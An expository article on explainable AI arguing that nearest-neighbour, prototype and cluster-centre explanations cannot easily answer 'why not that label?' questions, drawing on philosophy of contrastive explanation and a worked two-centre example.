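# Why example-based explanations cannot easily answer counterfactual questions about a classifier

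## What do example-based explanations show?

Example-based explanation is a family of methods in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. These methods explain a model's output by showing a person other cases, such as a training photograph that resembles the one being classified or a typical member of a class. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input (an image, a loan application, a patient's record) one label from a fixed set.

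Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a small black-and-white woodpecker to an identification tool, which labels it "downy woodpecker". The user expected "hairy woodpecker", a species with nearly the same plumage but a larger body and a longer bill. The photograph is the query sample, the input whose classification the user wants explained. "Hairy woodpecker" is the foil, the label that the user expected but the classifier did not give. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) used a similar situation as one of four test scenarios in *EUCA*, for which they interviewed 32 people with no technical background in AI. In that scenario, a user prepares for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool whose results sometimes conflict with what the user knows.

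Every possible photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with a single label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label switches. A neural network, the kind of classifier most image tools use, converts the image into a new vector of numbers at each layer, and the last layer computes the label from the vector before it. The space of these internal vectors is the network's latent space. Two pictures of the same species, one against snow and one against bark, may be far apart in pixel space but close together in latent space, because training tends to remove information that does not help separate the labels.

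### How the methods choose an example

The simplest method retrieves the nearest neighbour, the stored sample closest to the query sample. A program computes the distance from the query sample to every sample in the training set, sorts the results, and shows the closest one, or the closest few, with their labels. Everything then depends on the distance. If $q$ is the query sample, $x$ a stored sample and $g$ the function that carries an input to the network's last hidden layer, two common choices are

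$$d_{\text{input}}(q,x)=\lVert q-x\rVert_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{latent}}(q,x)=\lVert g(q)-g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The first formula does not use the network, so neighbours under it reveal something about the data but little about the classifier. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) of methods that draw their examples from the training data, credits the second formula to Caruana and colleagues (1999). Papernot and McDaniel later also searched the latent space, but compared the angle between two vectors instead of the distance between them. Other methods use the input features, weighted by their importance to the network. Kenny and Keane's COLE method compares attribution maps, which record how much each feature contributed to the output, so two photographs count as neighbours when their features contributed in similar ways. The same query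 sample can have a different nearest neighbour under each of these distances, and Poché and colleagues find no agreement in the literature on which is best.

A neighbour with the same label gives the user some confidence in the classification, because it shows that similar inputs are downy woodpeckers too. It can also help explain a mistake if the query sample has odd look-alikes. But neither formula requires the neighbour to have the same label. Participants interviewed by Jin and colleagues got confused when the similar examples had several different labels, and one complained of "too many choices". A designer can filter out neighbours with a different label, which makes the display tidier but hides a sign that the query sample may be close to the decision boundary.

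Prototypes represent a class, or part of one, and need not closely resemble the query sample. Papers differ on what makes an example representative. Jin and colleagues define a typical example as the instance to which the classifier gives the highest probability for the label, while Poché and colleagues place prototypes in the dense zones of a class. These definitions can select different examples, because the picture with the highest probability for "downy woodpecker" may be an unusually clear portrait that looks like few others in the class.

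Some methods select prototypes from existing samples, while others learn them during training. ProtoSelect, by Bien and Tibshirani, draws a ball of fixed radius around candidate samples and looks for a set of balls that covers each class. It tries to use few prototypes, leave few class members uncovered, and include few samples in balls of the wrong class. ProtoPNet, a neural network from 2019, learns its prototypes during training and ties each to a patch of a real training image. It classifies a new photograph by comparing patches of the photograph with each prototype and weighting the similarity scores by the learned connection between prototype and class, so the comparison is part of the computation that produces the label. A neighbour search usually runs on a finished classifier whose computation did not include the comparison. This is one reason to check separately whether the search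 results are faithful, meaning true to what the classifier computes and not merely plausible to a person.

Cluster centres come from algorithms that sort samples into groups of near neighbours. The centre is the average of the group, $c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, and may not match any real sample. Averaging a hundred woodpecker photographs pixel by pixel gives a blur, while averaging their latent vectors gives a vector with no corresponding photograph, so showing it requires finding a real sample nearby or generating an image. An alternative called k-medoids uses a member of the group as the centre, and Poché and colleagues count such centres as prototypes. Either kind of centre supports the claim that the query sample belongs with this group and that most of the group has this label.

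The remaining type works on a different principle. An influential training sample is one whose removal from the training set would noticeably change the classifier's output for the query sample. The direct way to find it is to take out one sample, train the classifier again and compare, then repeat for all the others, which is too expensive for large models. In 2017 Koh and Liang popularised an approximation that needs no retraining:

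$$I(z_j,z_q)=-\nabla_\theta\, l(z_q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, l(z_j).$$

Here $l$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, and $z_j$ and $z_q$ are the training sample and the query sample with their labels. The right-hand gradient measures how the training sample affects the parameters, and the left-hand gradient measures how sensitive the query sample's loss is to a change in them. The matrix $H$, which holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, accounts for how much the other training samples limit that change. A positive result means that giving the training sample more weight would raise the query sample's loss, so the training sample is harmful for that query.

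Influential samples can look quite unlike the query sample, because outliers with a high training loss strongly affect the parameters. They can also harm the prediction for a test image with the same label, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows two training images that do. According to Poché and colleagues, Basu and colleagues found influence estimates fragile in deep networks, where the mathematical assumptions behind the formula generally fail. A later paper argues that the estimates are still useful because they approximate a different quantity from the one people had compared them with. Influence answers a "what if" question about the training set, namely what the output would be if a particular picture had been missing from it, but the woodpecker user wants to know about the bird in the photograph.

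### The case for examples

Advocates point out that retrieved examples, such as a training photograph of a woodpecker, are real. Using them avoids two problems with generating new images. Poché and colleagues argue that no one can currently prove that a generated image belongs to the distribution of real ones. Generation also uses a second model to explain the first, and the second model may itself need explaining.

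Examples also ask little of the person who looks at them. Jin and colleagues searched the technical literature for forms of explanation that need no background in AI, and similar, typical and counterfactual examples all made their list of twelve. Their participants took to similar examples at once. "I don't have to think about them before figuring it out", one said of the bird scenario. In a scenario about diabetes, the same participant, aged 33, doubted a prediction of high risk until reading about a comparable person who did develop the disease: "It happened to this person who sounds a lot like me." (Typical examples did less well, as most participants took them for more similar examples.)

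The last argument for example-based explanations is that people often handle a new situation by recalling an old one. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI modelled on this habit, retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises the solution where it does not fit, and retains the result for later. Poché and colleagues note that it is popular in medicine and other fields where a system has to justify its results, and cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. Fan and colleagues give the everyday example of a buyer who is unmoved by product statistics but may listen closely to another customer's experience.

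Most of this is probably right, but it is less clear how much the examples explain. Fan and colleagues themselves call the practice "more like a sanity check", because a few selected cases reveal little about how a network works internally. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) rank examples last of four types of explanation, below rules, the meanings of hidden neurons and scores for feature importance. They do so because an example is implicit, so the viewer has to work out what matters about it, whereas a rule states its conditions.

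Viewers may be unable to work out which similarities between an example and the input matter. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) points out that in high-dimensional data the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret, and *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) observes that prototype methods often assume knowledge of the subject that non-experts lack. A doctor who recalls an earlier patient usually knows which similarities matter, but a retrieved photograph comes with no indication of which ones do.

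Jin and colleagues also report from their interviews that similar examples did not reveal how the AI reached its decision, and that participants compared the cases and filled in a process of their own. One participant came to trust a prediction because of the diabetes story, without learning anything about how the model had made it. Another planned to check whether their own answer appeared among the labels of the similar examples, to judge whether the AI was "completely unreliable or just need some improvement". This seems a sensible use, and it is about as close as similar examples come to addressing the foil. A hairy woodpecker among the similar examples suggests that the user's guess was reasonable, but it does not explain why the classifier gave the other label.

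### Counterfactual examples under the same name

Surveys use the term "example-based" more broadly. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scoping review, gives "record-based", "instance-based" and "case-based" as other names for example-based methods, and lists counterfactuals and contrastive explanations among them, along with prototypes and influence functions. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) describes example-based methods as selecting representative samples from the dataset, and names counterfactuals as a common approach among them.

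Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, use a refused loan to distinguish counterfactual from semi-factual explanations. The applicant could learn from a counterfactual explanation that a slightly lower request would have succeeded, or from a semi-factual one that the refusal would have stood even if the request had been slightly lower. Kenny and Keane place both, along with ordinary factual examples, under explanation by example, whereas Zhang and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations under rules.

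The surveys disagree because they sort by format. A counterfactual can take the form of a feature, a rule or a whole sample, as Jin and colleagues note, and once it is a sample it looks like any other example on the screen. For the question of what an explanation can answer, the basis of selection matters more. Poché and colleagues write the two selections as follows, with $h$ for the classifier:

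$$\text{counterfactual}=\arg\min_{x:\,h(x)\neq h(q)} d(q,x),\qquad \text{semi-factual}=\arg\max_{x:\,h(x)=h(q)} d(q,x).$$

The counterfactual is the closest candidate with a different label, and the semi-factual is the farthest candidate with the same label. Taken literally, the second formula could pick a sample at the far end of the class, away from any relevant boundary, so the survey adds that a semi-factual should lie near the decision boundary and in the direction of the closest sample with a different label. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) describes a generative method in which the semi-factual is the last instance generated before the label changes.

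The formulas do not specify where the candidates come from. If they can be any possible input, the result can be a changed version of the query sample, here the user's own photograph with the bird's bill lengthened, which is a counterfactual in the strict sense. If they must come from the training set, the result is the nearest unlike neighbour, here somebody else's photograph of a different bird. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) draws candidates from the training set and still calls the result a counterfactual, on the grounds that it is always a realistic instance.

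The table below extends a comparison of similar, typical and counterfactual examples by Jin and colleagues.

| Type of example | Resemblance to the query sample | Label, compared with the query sample's | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | As close as possible | Same or different | Inputs like this one get this label |
| Prototype | Close or distant | Same | This is what the class looks like |
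| Cluster centre | Close, if the group is tight | Usually the same | The input belongs to this group |
| Influential training sample | Close or distant | Same or different | The output depends on this training sample |
| Semi-factual | Distant, within the label | Same | The label would survive this much change |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | As close as a different label allows | Different | An input this similar gets another label |

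Here, "example-based explanation" means real samples or centres that a method retrieves because they resemble the query sample, which is the most useful sense of the unqualified term. The difficulty with "why not" questions applies to these examples, but may not extend to everything that surveys call example-based. The nearest unlike neighbour is the strongest objection to extending it, because it is a real training sample and can put an actual hairy woodpecker next to the user's photograph. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* also cites some support from 2004 research, which found that examples near class boundaries often offer more insight than the closest ones.

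Jin and colleagues recorded mixed reactions to counterfactual examples. One participant in the bird scenario said the examples showed the difference between two species and helped with remembering it, but also worried that they might "remember the wrong thing" because the two birds looked so alike. The examples were mock-ups on paper cards, so participants were reacting to a format, not to the output of a working system. The cards also highlighted the differing features, which a nearest-unlike-neighbour search does not do by itself, so the praise may owe as much to the highlighting as to the second bird.

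## How does "Why this label?" differ from "Why not that one?"

A person who asks why a classifier gave a label wants to know what led to it, while a person who asks why it did not give another label wants to know what would have had to be different. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the two questions with Alice, who fails to qualify for a loan. "Her annual income is $20K" answers the first question, and "with $35K she would have qualified" answers the second. Both answers mention income, but the questions differ more when there are more than two possible labels, because the answer to the second then depends on which other label the person has in mind. Philosophers studied this problem long before classifiers existed.

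### The difference condition

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, argues that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and he separates plain why-questions from contrastive ones. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses a famine in India to show that which cause explains an event depends on the foil, the alternative it is contrasted with. Drought and the government's failure to build up food reserves were both causes of the famine. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year and not in other years, but it does not explain why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. For that, one might cite the lack of reserves.

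Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. His main example is Smith, who contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, while Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill.

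The same applies to the woodpecker photograph. Black-and-white plumage is presumably one cause of the label "downy woodpecker", and it may explain why the tool did not answer "robin". Hairy woodpeckers have nearly the same plumage, so it cannot explain why the tool did not answer "hairy woodpecker", but the length of the bill might. A retrieved photograph of another downy woodpecker shows both the plumage and the bill, without indicating to the user that only the bill counts against "hairy woodpecker".

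Lewis had proposed a different test, which asks for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In 1979 he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, but his wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain the choice. The difference condition would rule it out because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

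Lipton admits that his model is too simple. It needs an account of what counts as a counterpart, since the lack of an invitation from Cambridge is irrelevant to the choice between Monash and Oxford. It also has to account for several differences at once, some of which may work against each other. This second problem is severe for images, because two photographs of birds can differ in almost every pixel.

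In practice, people also often leave the foil out. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. In their experiment, 200 people read 15 short everyday scenes. One group chose which contrast a questioner had in mind, for example why Sally opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. None of the scenes involved a classifier, but the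 result is a reason for caution about systems that assume the foil is the most similar other class. Letting the user name the foil would be safer.

### Temple's objection

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that to answer "why P rather than Q?", it is enough to explain "P and not Q". Classifiers seem to fit this view because their labels exclude one another. If the tool answered "downy woodpecker", it did not answer "hairy woodpecker", so once the user knows why it gave the first answer, there may seem to be nothing left to explain.

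Lipton calls this two-step account the exclusion model and raises two objections to it. The first is that many contrasts involve events that could both have happened. Smith's paresis did nothing to protect Jones, so no explanation of Smith's illness can show that Jones had to stay healthy. The second applies directly to classifiers because it concerns outcomes that do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does particularly well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. The exclusion model cannot account for this difference, because it implies that anything that explains Johnson's win explains equally well why he beat each rival.

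A defender of Temple could reply that the altitude is only part of the explanation, and that a complete one would cover every rival. For a classifier, a complete explanation might be a full trace of the computation, including the scores for all labels and the rule that the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Such a trace would imply that the classifier did not choose "hairy woodpecker". But Lipton doubts that a complete explanation gives people what they ask for. He imagines that God gives the owner of a car belching black smoke a full deductive explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation are also needed for the car to run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify what to repair.

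The dispute is unresolved. Several other philosophers, including Christopher Hitchcock and Michael Strevens, have also argued that explaining a contrast means, at least in part, explaining the plain event. But the dispute matters less for example-based explanations than one might expect. Even if Temple is right, the examples would have to explain fully why the classifier gave its label, and a few similar photographs don't come close to doing that.

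### Miller's definition, worked through on a classifier

Tim Miller, who surveyed research on human explanation for AI researchers, later turned these ideas into a formal definition. It uses structural causal models, in which each variable gets its value from an equation over the others, and an intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) restates the definition compactly. Miller illustrates it with a classifier of arthropods, and a version with only three features is enough to show how it works.

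| Label | Legs | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 |

This classifier gives a label when all three features match a row, and otherwise answers "unknown". The query sample has six legs, five eyes and two wings, so it gets the label "fly". The user expected "beetle". Miller's answer is a pair, with the actual values of some features on one side and alternative values of the same features on the other. If only the three features count as possible causes, the pair has to meet five conditions:

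1. The actual values are part of a cause of the label. All three features pass, because a change to any one of them would lose the label "fly".
2. The foil is false. The classifier did not answer "beetle".
3. Under some intervention, the alternative values are part of a cause of the foil. If an intervention sets the number of eyes to two, the classifier answers "beetle", and the two eyes are part of the reason.
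4. Every feature in the pair has different values on the two sides. This is the difference condition, and it removes legs and wings, which are the same for flies and beetles.
5. The pair leaves out no feature that meets the other conditions.

This leaves only "five eyes rather than two" as the answer. If the user had expected "spider", all three features would meet the conditions, and the answer would be six legs rather than eight, five eyes rather than eight, and two wings rather than none. The six legs are a cause of the label "fly" in both cases, but they belong in the answer only when the foil is "spider".

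Miller adds that a contrastive cause becomes an explanation only if the questioner is certain of the label and of the foil's absence, but uncertain about the values in the pair. For example, someone who has already counted the insect's eyes learns nothing from being told the number.

This layer is the weak part. Miller took it from a definition of explanation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that Halpern has since revised, and McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's version has the same faults as the original. In one test case, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire. If the questioner thinks either, both or neither could have happened, the original definition yields no explanation, because it requires the fire to be certain beforehand. The revised definition accepts either the lightning or the match. McAreavey and Liu propose two repaired versions of Miller's definition,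 and both keep the pair of actual and alternative values.

### The same case or a second one

Miller's definition has two variants, which McAreavey and Liu call counterfactual and bi-factual. In the counterfactual variant, the foil is an outcome that did not happen in the same case, as in "Why did this insect get the label 'fly' rather than 'beetle'?" In the bi-factual variant, both events happened, as in "Why did this insect get the label 'fly' when that one got 'beetle'?"

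A retrieved example fits the bi-factual question much better than the counterfactual one, because it is a second real case with its own label that the user can compare with the query sample. The two labels must differ, though, since two photographs labelled "downy woodpecker" present no contrast to explain. Even a hairy woodpecker from the training set does not directly answer the counterfactual question. It may differ from the query sample in its bill, perch, lighting and camera angle, and the comparison does not show which of these differences would have changed the label of the user's photograph.

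Lipton offers the best argument that the second case can help with the first question. He thinks that people who ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis usually want to know about Smith alone, and that Jones stands in for a Smith who stayed healthy. The stand-in is useful because the direct question is too vague. Asking what would have been different if the effect had not occurred means reasoning backwards from effect to cause, and there are usually too many possible answers, just as there are countless ways Johnson could have lost the race.

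A specific foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. It narrows the alternative, for instance from "Johnson lost" to "Johnson lost to Christie". It also holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common, even if the questioner does not know all the similarities. If Smith and Jones had the same diet, the question excludes diet even if nobody mentions it. Using a photograph of a hairy woodpecker on the same kind of branch as the foil would likewise exclude the branch.

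This counts in favour of examples, but it depends on how closely the two cases match, and a second case is less necessary with classifiers than in medicine. Lipton notes that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, and that people use a second instance because they cannot observe what would have happened to the first. Anyone with access to a classifier can test the counterfactual directly by lengthening the bill in the photograph, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the classifier again, though the edit may be hard to do well.

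### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Computer scientists who work with logical definitions draw the same line between the two questions. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, set out both sides. Let $q$ be the query sample, $h$ the classifier, and $A$ and $B$ sets of features. A sufficient reason, which they call an abductive explanation, is a set $A$ that fixes the label whatever values the other features take:

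$$\forall x:\;\big(x_i=q_i \text{ for all } i\in A\big)\;\Rightarrow\; h(x)=h(q).$$

A contrastive explanation in their sense is a set $B$ whose features can change the label while all the others stay as they are:

$$\exists x:\;\big(x_i=q_i \text{ for all } i\notin B\big)\;\wedge\; h(x)\neq h(q).$$

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if any feature is left out. The running example has three features with values 0 or 1, and a classifier that outputs 1 if $x_3=1$ or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. The classifier outputs 0 for the query sample $(1,0,0)$. The only sufficient reason is $\{x_2,x_3\}$, because the output stays at 0 as long as $x_2$ and $x_3$ both stay at 0. There are two contrastive explanations, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, because changing either feature alone changes the output to 1.

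Each sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. This is because fixing the label means ruling out every change that would produce a different one. Someone with the complete list of sufficient reasons could therefore work out all the contrastive explanations, so "why" and "why not" are not independent questions.

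The link helps less in practice than this suggests. A single sufficient reason is not the complete list. The sets name features without giving their new values, and the formula above accepts a change to any other label, whether or not it is the foil. Amgoud and Cooper have a small example in which the last two points matter. A classifier chooses an outing for a friend from the weather and her favourite activity. On a freezing day, for a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. It would have chosen the mountain if she had liked skiing, and the beach if the day had been hot. A friend who liked climbing would still have gone to the cinema, so "it depends on her favourite activity" is not a full answer even for someone who hoped for the mountain. (Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" for new values that are sufficient to change the decision, which is nearly the opposite of the usage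 here.)

Under these formulas, a similar example with the same label establishes very little, because a sufficient reason covers every input that shares certain features with the query sample, and the example is only one such input. An example with a different label proves that the label would change if every feature that differs between the two samples took the example's value. But that set of features is rarely minimal, and for two photographs it may contain nearly all the pixels.

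Ignatiev and colleagues then connect both notions to counterfactuals. In the tradition of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in all the closest possible worlds where its condition is met. For a classifier, this means finding every closest input with a different label. In the three-feature example, the result is "if $x_2$ or $x_3$ had been 1, the output would have been 1". The list of such inputs can become very long, so they propose a more limited kind, the conjunctive counterfactual, which specifies the features to change, one input that shows their new values, and the unchanged features that must stay as they are. In the example, changing $x_2$ to 1 gives the output 1 as long as $x_1$ stays at 1, whatever happens to $x_3$. Changing $x_3$ to 1 gives the output 1 regardless of the other two features.

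The method for computing one combines the two older notions:

1. Find a contrastive explanation $B$ of the query sample, together with a changed input $y$ that has a different label.
2. Find a sufficient reason $A$ for the label of $y$ that includes all of $B$. The paper proves that there always is one.
3. Report $B$ as the features to change, $y$ as the source of their new values, and the rest of $A$ as the features to keep.

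A guaranteed answer to "why not?" for the query sample therefore contains an answer to "why?" for the changed input. The features to keep play a role similar to that of the similarities between Smith and Jones in Lipton's account, except that the algorithm lists them explicitly.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. For ensembles of decision trees, finding a conjunctive counterfactual took 2.1 seconds on average, while the search for all closest inputs hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases. The median number of features to change was one, while the median number to keep was seven for the tree ensembles and 17 for small neural networks. A user told only to change one feature is therefore missing most of what makes the advice reliable. The datasets had at most 60 features and the networks only 24 hidden neurons, so these results do not show that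 the method would work for a classifier of photographs.

### Removing the examples from the training data

Influence estimates are based on asking what would happen if samples were missing from the training set, and the same question applies to retrieved examples. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested this directly for nearest neighbours in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

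To choose a space in which to search for neighbours, they first checked, layer by layer, how often the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's output for 1,000 test images from each dataset. Agreement was highest at the last layer, at 99.8% for MNIST and 88.1% for CIFAR-10, so they used that layer. Then, for each of 500 random test images, they removed the nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images, trained a new network from scratch on the remaining data, and compared its label and loss with the original network's.

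On MNIST the label changed for at most 1% of the test images. On CIFAR-10 it changed for between 19% and 23%, but this is weaker evidence that the neighbours matter than it seems, because removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the rest of the training set usually contains enough information to compensate for the missing neighbours. The average loss on the CIFAR-10 test images also fell after the removal, whereas one would expect it to rise if the neighbours had been supporting the prediction.

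Retraining a network from scratch changes it somewhat anyway, which probably explains at least part of this. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report removing random images for comparison, so we cannot tell how many of the labels changed because of the neighbours. They did compare neighbours with the most influential training samples and found similar rates, between 19% and 23% on CIFAR-10 and zero on MNIST. But they used only 100 test images, looked for influential samples among only 1,000 training images, and retrained only the last layer, so this comparison does not settle the question either.

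Even a perfect version of this experiment would not answer the user's question. Let $h_D$ be the classifier trained on the dataset $D$, and $N$ the retrieved neighbours. The experiment computes $h_{D\setminus N}(q)$, the label that a classifier trained without those neighbours would give the same photograph $q$. The user wants a changed photograph $q'$ that the original classifier $h_D$ would label "hairy woodpecker". Suppose removing five photographs of downy woodpeckers changed the label to "hairy woodpecker". A developer might then check those five for wrong labels or look for more pictures like them. The user would know that the label depended on those photographs, but not whether the bill, the body size or something in the background had decided it.

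## What do a nearest neighbour and a cluster centre leave unsaid?

Suppose the tool shows the woodpecker user a photograph of another downy woodpecker, or the real sample closest to the centre of a cluster of them. The case against such an example as an answer to "why not hairy woodpecker?" has four steps:

1. An example with the same label contains no foil. The user sees two downy woodpeckers, and whatever differs between them did not change the label.
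2. The search selected the example by its distance from the query sample, and a distance adds the differences in all features into one number. One large difference and many small ones can give the same result.
3. The user can see that the two photographs have a lot in common, but not which of the common features mattered to the classifier.
4. Neither the example nor its distance indicates where the label would change, so the user cannot tell which change to the photograph would have produced "hairy woodpecker".

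A retrieved hairy woodpecker would supply the foil, but its distance from the query sample would still be a single number.

Designers often have a good reason to leave out examples with the foil label. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, require the most similar training sample to have the label that the classifier gave. Otherwise the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog", and users may ignore the classifier even when it is right. The requirement makes sense when the question is "why this label?", but a method that always meets it never shows an example with the foil label.

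Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, illustrates a problem with distances using 172 mathematics journals, which are sorted into four quality categories and scored on five measures, such as citations per year. The manager of a journal rated B learns that a similar journal is also rated B, but may still wonder whether the difference between them is really small or big enough to justify an A. Distances often have no fixed scale, so it is hard to judge whether two cases are similar enough. Hüllermeier adds that a meaningful distance has to weight the features by importance and allow for interactions between them. This can make the distance hard to understand, and a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

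It is also unclear which other inputs an example applies to. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) measures whether all the inputs to which an explanation applies get the same label. Anyone can check whether an explanation such as "contains a zebra" applies to another picture. A prototype could apply to every input that has it as its nearest prototype, but a person can't check that without the full set of prototypes. It could also apply to every input within some distance of it, but then someone has to choose the distance. No one has to choose a distance for the closest counterfactual, because if it lies at distance $r$ from the query sample, every input closer than $r$ has the query sample's label.

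### A worked example with two centres

A nearest-centre classifier gives each input the label of the closest centre, so showing the user that centre is a completely faithful explanation. If the explanation still leaves something out, the reason is not unfaithfulness. Suppose there are two centres, $A=(2,0,1)$ and $B=(0,2,1)$, and the query sample is $x=(2,1,5)$.

| Feature | $x$ | $A$ | $B$ | Squared difference, $x$ and $A$ | Squared difference, $x$ and $B$ |
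|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | | | 17 | 21 |

The squared distance is smaller for $A$, so $x$ gets the label A. Both centres have the same value for feature 3, so it adds 16 to both squared distances, and changing it in $x$ cannot change the label. If its value in $x$ were 1, the squared distances would be 1 and 5, and the gap would still be 4. But a user who compares $x$ with $B$ finds by far the largest difference in feature 3, and might well conclude that this is why $x$ did not get the label B. In a bird classifier, feature 3 might be the brightness of the photograph. If pictures of the two species are equally bright on average, an overexposed picture is far from both centres for a reason unrelated to the species.

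The whole gap of 4 comes from feature 1. Feature 2 contributes nothing because $x$ lies midway between the centres on that feature. Feature 2 still matters, though, since changing it would also close the gap. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is $(-0.5,+0.5,0)$, which gives the point $(1.5,1.5,5)$. At that point, the squared distances to both centres are 18.5, and any further step in the same direction gives the label B.

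This change has a length of about 0.71, while the distance from $x$ to $A$ is about 4.12. Some inputs labelled B are therefore much closer to $x$ than $A$, the centre that is meant to explain $x$'s label. The user could not learn this from the centre or from its distance to $x$.

"Smallest" here means smallest in straight-line distance. If we instead measure a change by adding up the absolute changes in each feature, either lowering feature 1 by 1 or raising feature 2 by 1 is just as good. The best advice to the user therefore depends on how we measure a change, but none of these options involves feature 3.

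### Only the direction between the centres counts

The example follows from a general rule. Let $s(x)$ be the squared distance to $B$ minus the squared distance to $A$, so that a positive value means label A. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$\begin{aligned} s(x)&=\lVert x-B\rVert^2-\lVert x-A\rVert^2\\ &=\big(\lVert x\rVert^2-2B^{\top}x+\lVert B\rVert^2\big)-\big(\lVert x\rVert^2-2A^{\top}x+\lVert A\rVert^2\big)\\ &=2(A-B)^{\top}x+\lVert B\rVert^2-\lVert A\rVert^2 . \end{aligned}$$

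The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancels, leaving an expression that is linear in $x$. Each feature's weight is twice the difference between the two centres in that feature. In the example, $s(x)=4x_1-4x_2$, so feature 3 has a weight of zero and the boundary is where features 1 and 2 are equal. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, derive the same weights for k-means, the standard algorithm for finding cluster centres. They object that prototypes alone "do not reveal which features made them prototypical".

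If $x$ moves at right angles to the line between the centres, $s(x)$ stays the same. The shortest way to the boundary runs parallel to that line:

$$\delta=-\frac{s(x)}{2\lVert A-B\rVert^2}\,(A-B).$$

With $s(x)=4$ and $\lVert A-B\rVert^2=8$, this gives the change $(-0.5,+0.5,0)$. The questions "how does $x$ differ from $B$?" and "why is $x$ not $B$?" therefore have different answers. The answer to the first is $x-B=(2,-1,4)$. The answer to the second depends on $A-B=(2,-2,0)$ and on how far $x$ is from the boundary. This agrees with the difference condition, under which a feature that both centres share cannot explain the contrast.

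The answer also depends on the foil. Suppose there is a third centre, $C=(2,0,11)$, at a squared distance of 37 from $x$. It differs from $A$ only in feature 3, so only that feature matters to "why not C?", although it was irrelevant to "why not B?". Raising feature 3 of $x$ from 5 to 6 reaches the boundary between A and C. Centre $A$ and its distance from $x$ are the same in both cases, so an explanation consisting only of these cannot distinguish the two questions.

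Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, turn the rule into a method for classifiers with any number of labelled prototypes. For each prototype with the foil's label, the method looks for the smallest change that brings the query sample closer to this prototype than to any prototype with a different label. It then keeps the smallest of these changes. Each comparison between two prototypes is a linear inequality of the kind above, so standard optimisation programs can solve the problem quickly. On breast cancer data, with the simplest type of classifier, the average change was 1.96, compared with 3.26 for a general-purpose search that ignored the classifier's structure.

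Replacing the query sample with the foil's prototype always satisfies these inequalities, so showing the prototype identifies a change that would work. That change is usually far larger than necessary. In the example, moving from $x$ to $B$ is a step of about 4.58 instead of 0.71, and most of it is in the irrelevant feature.

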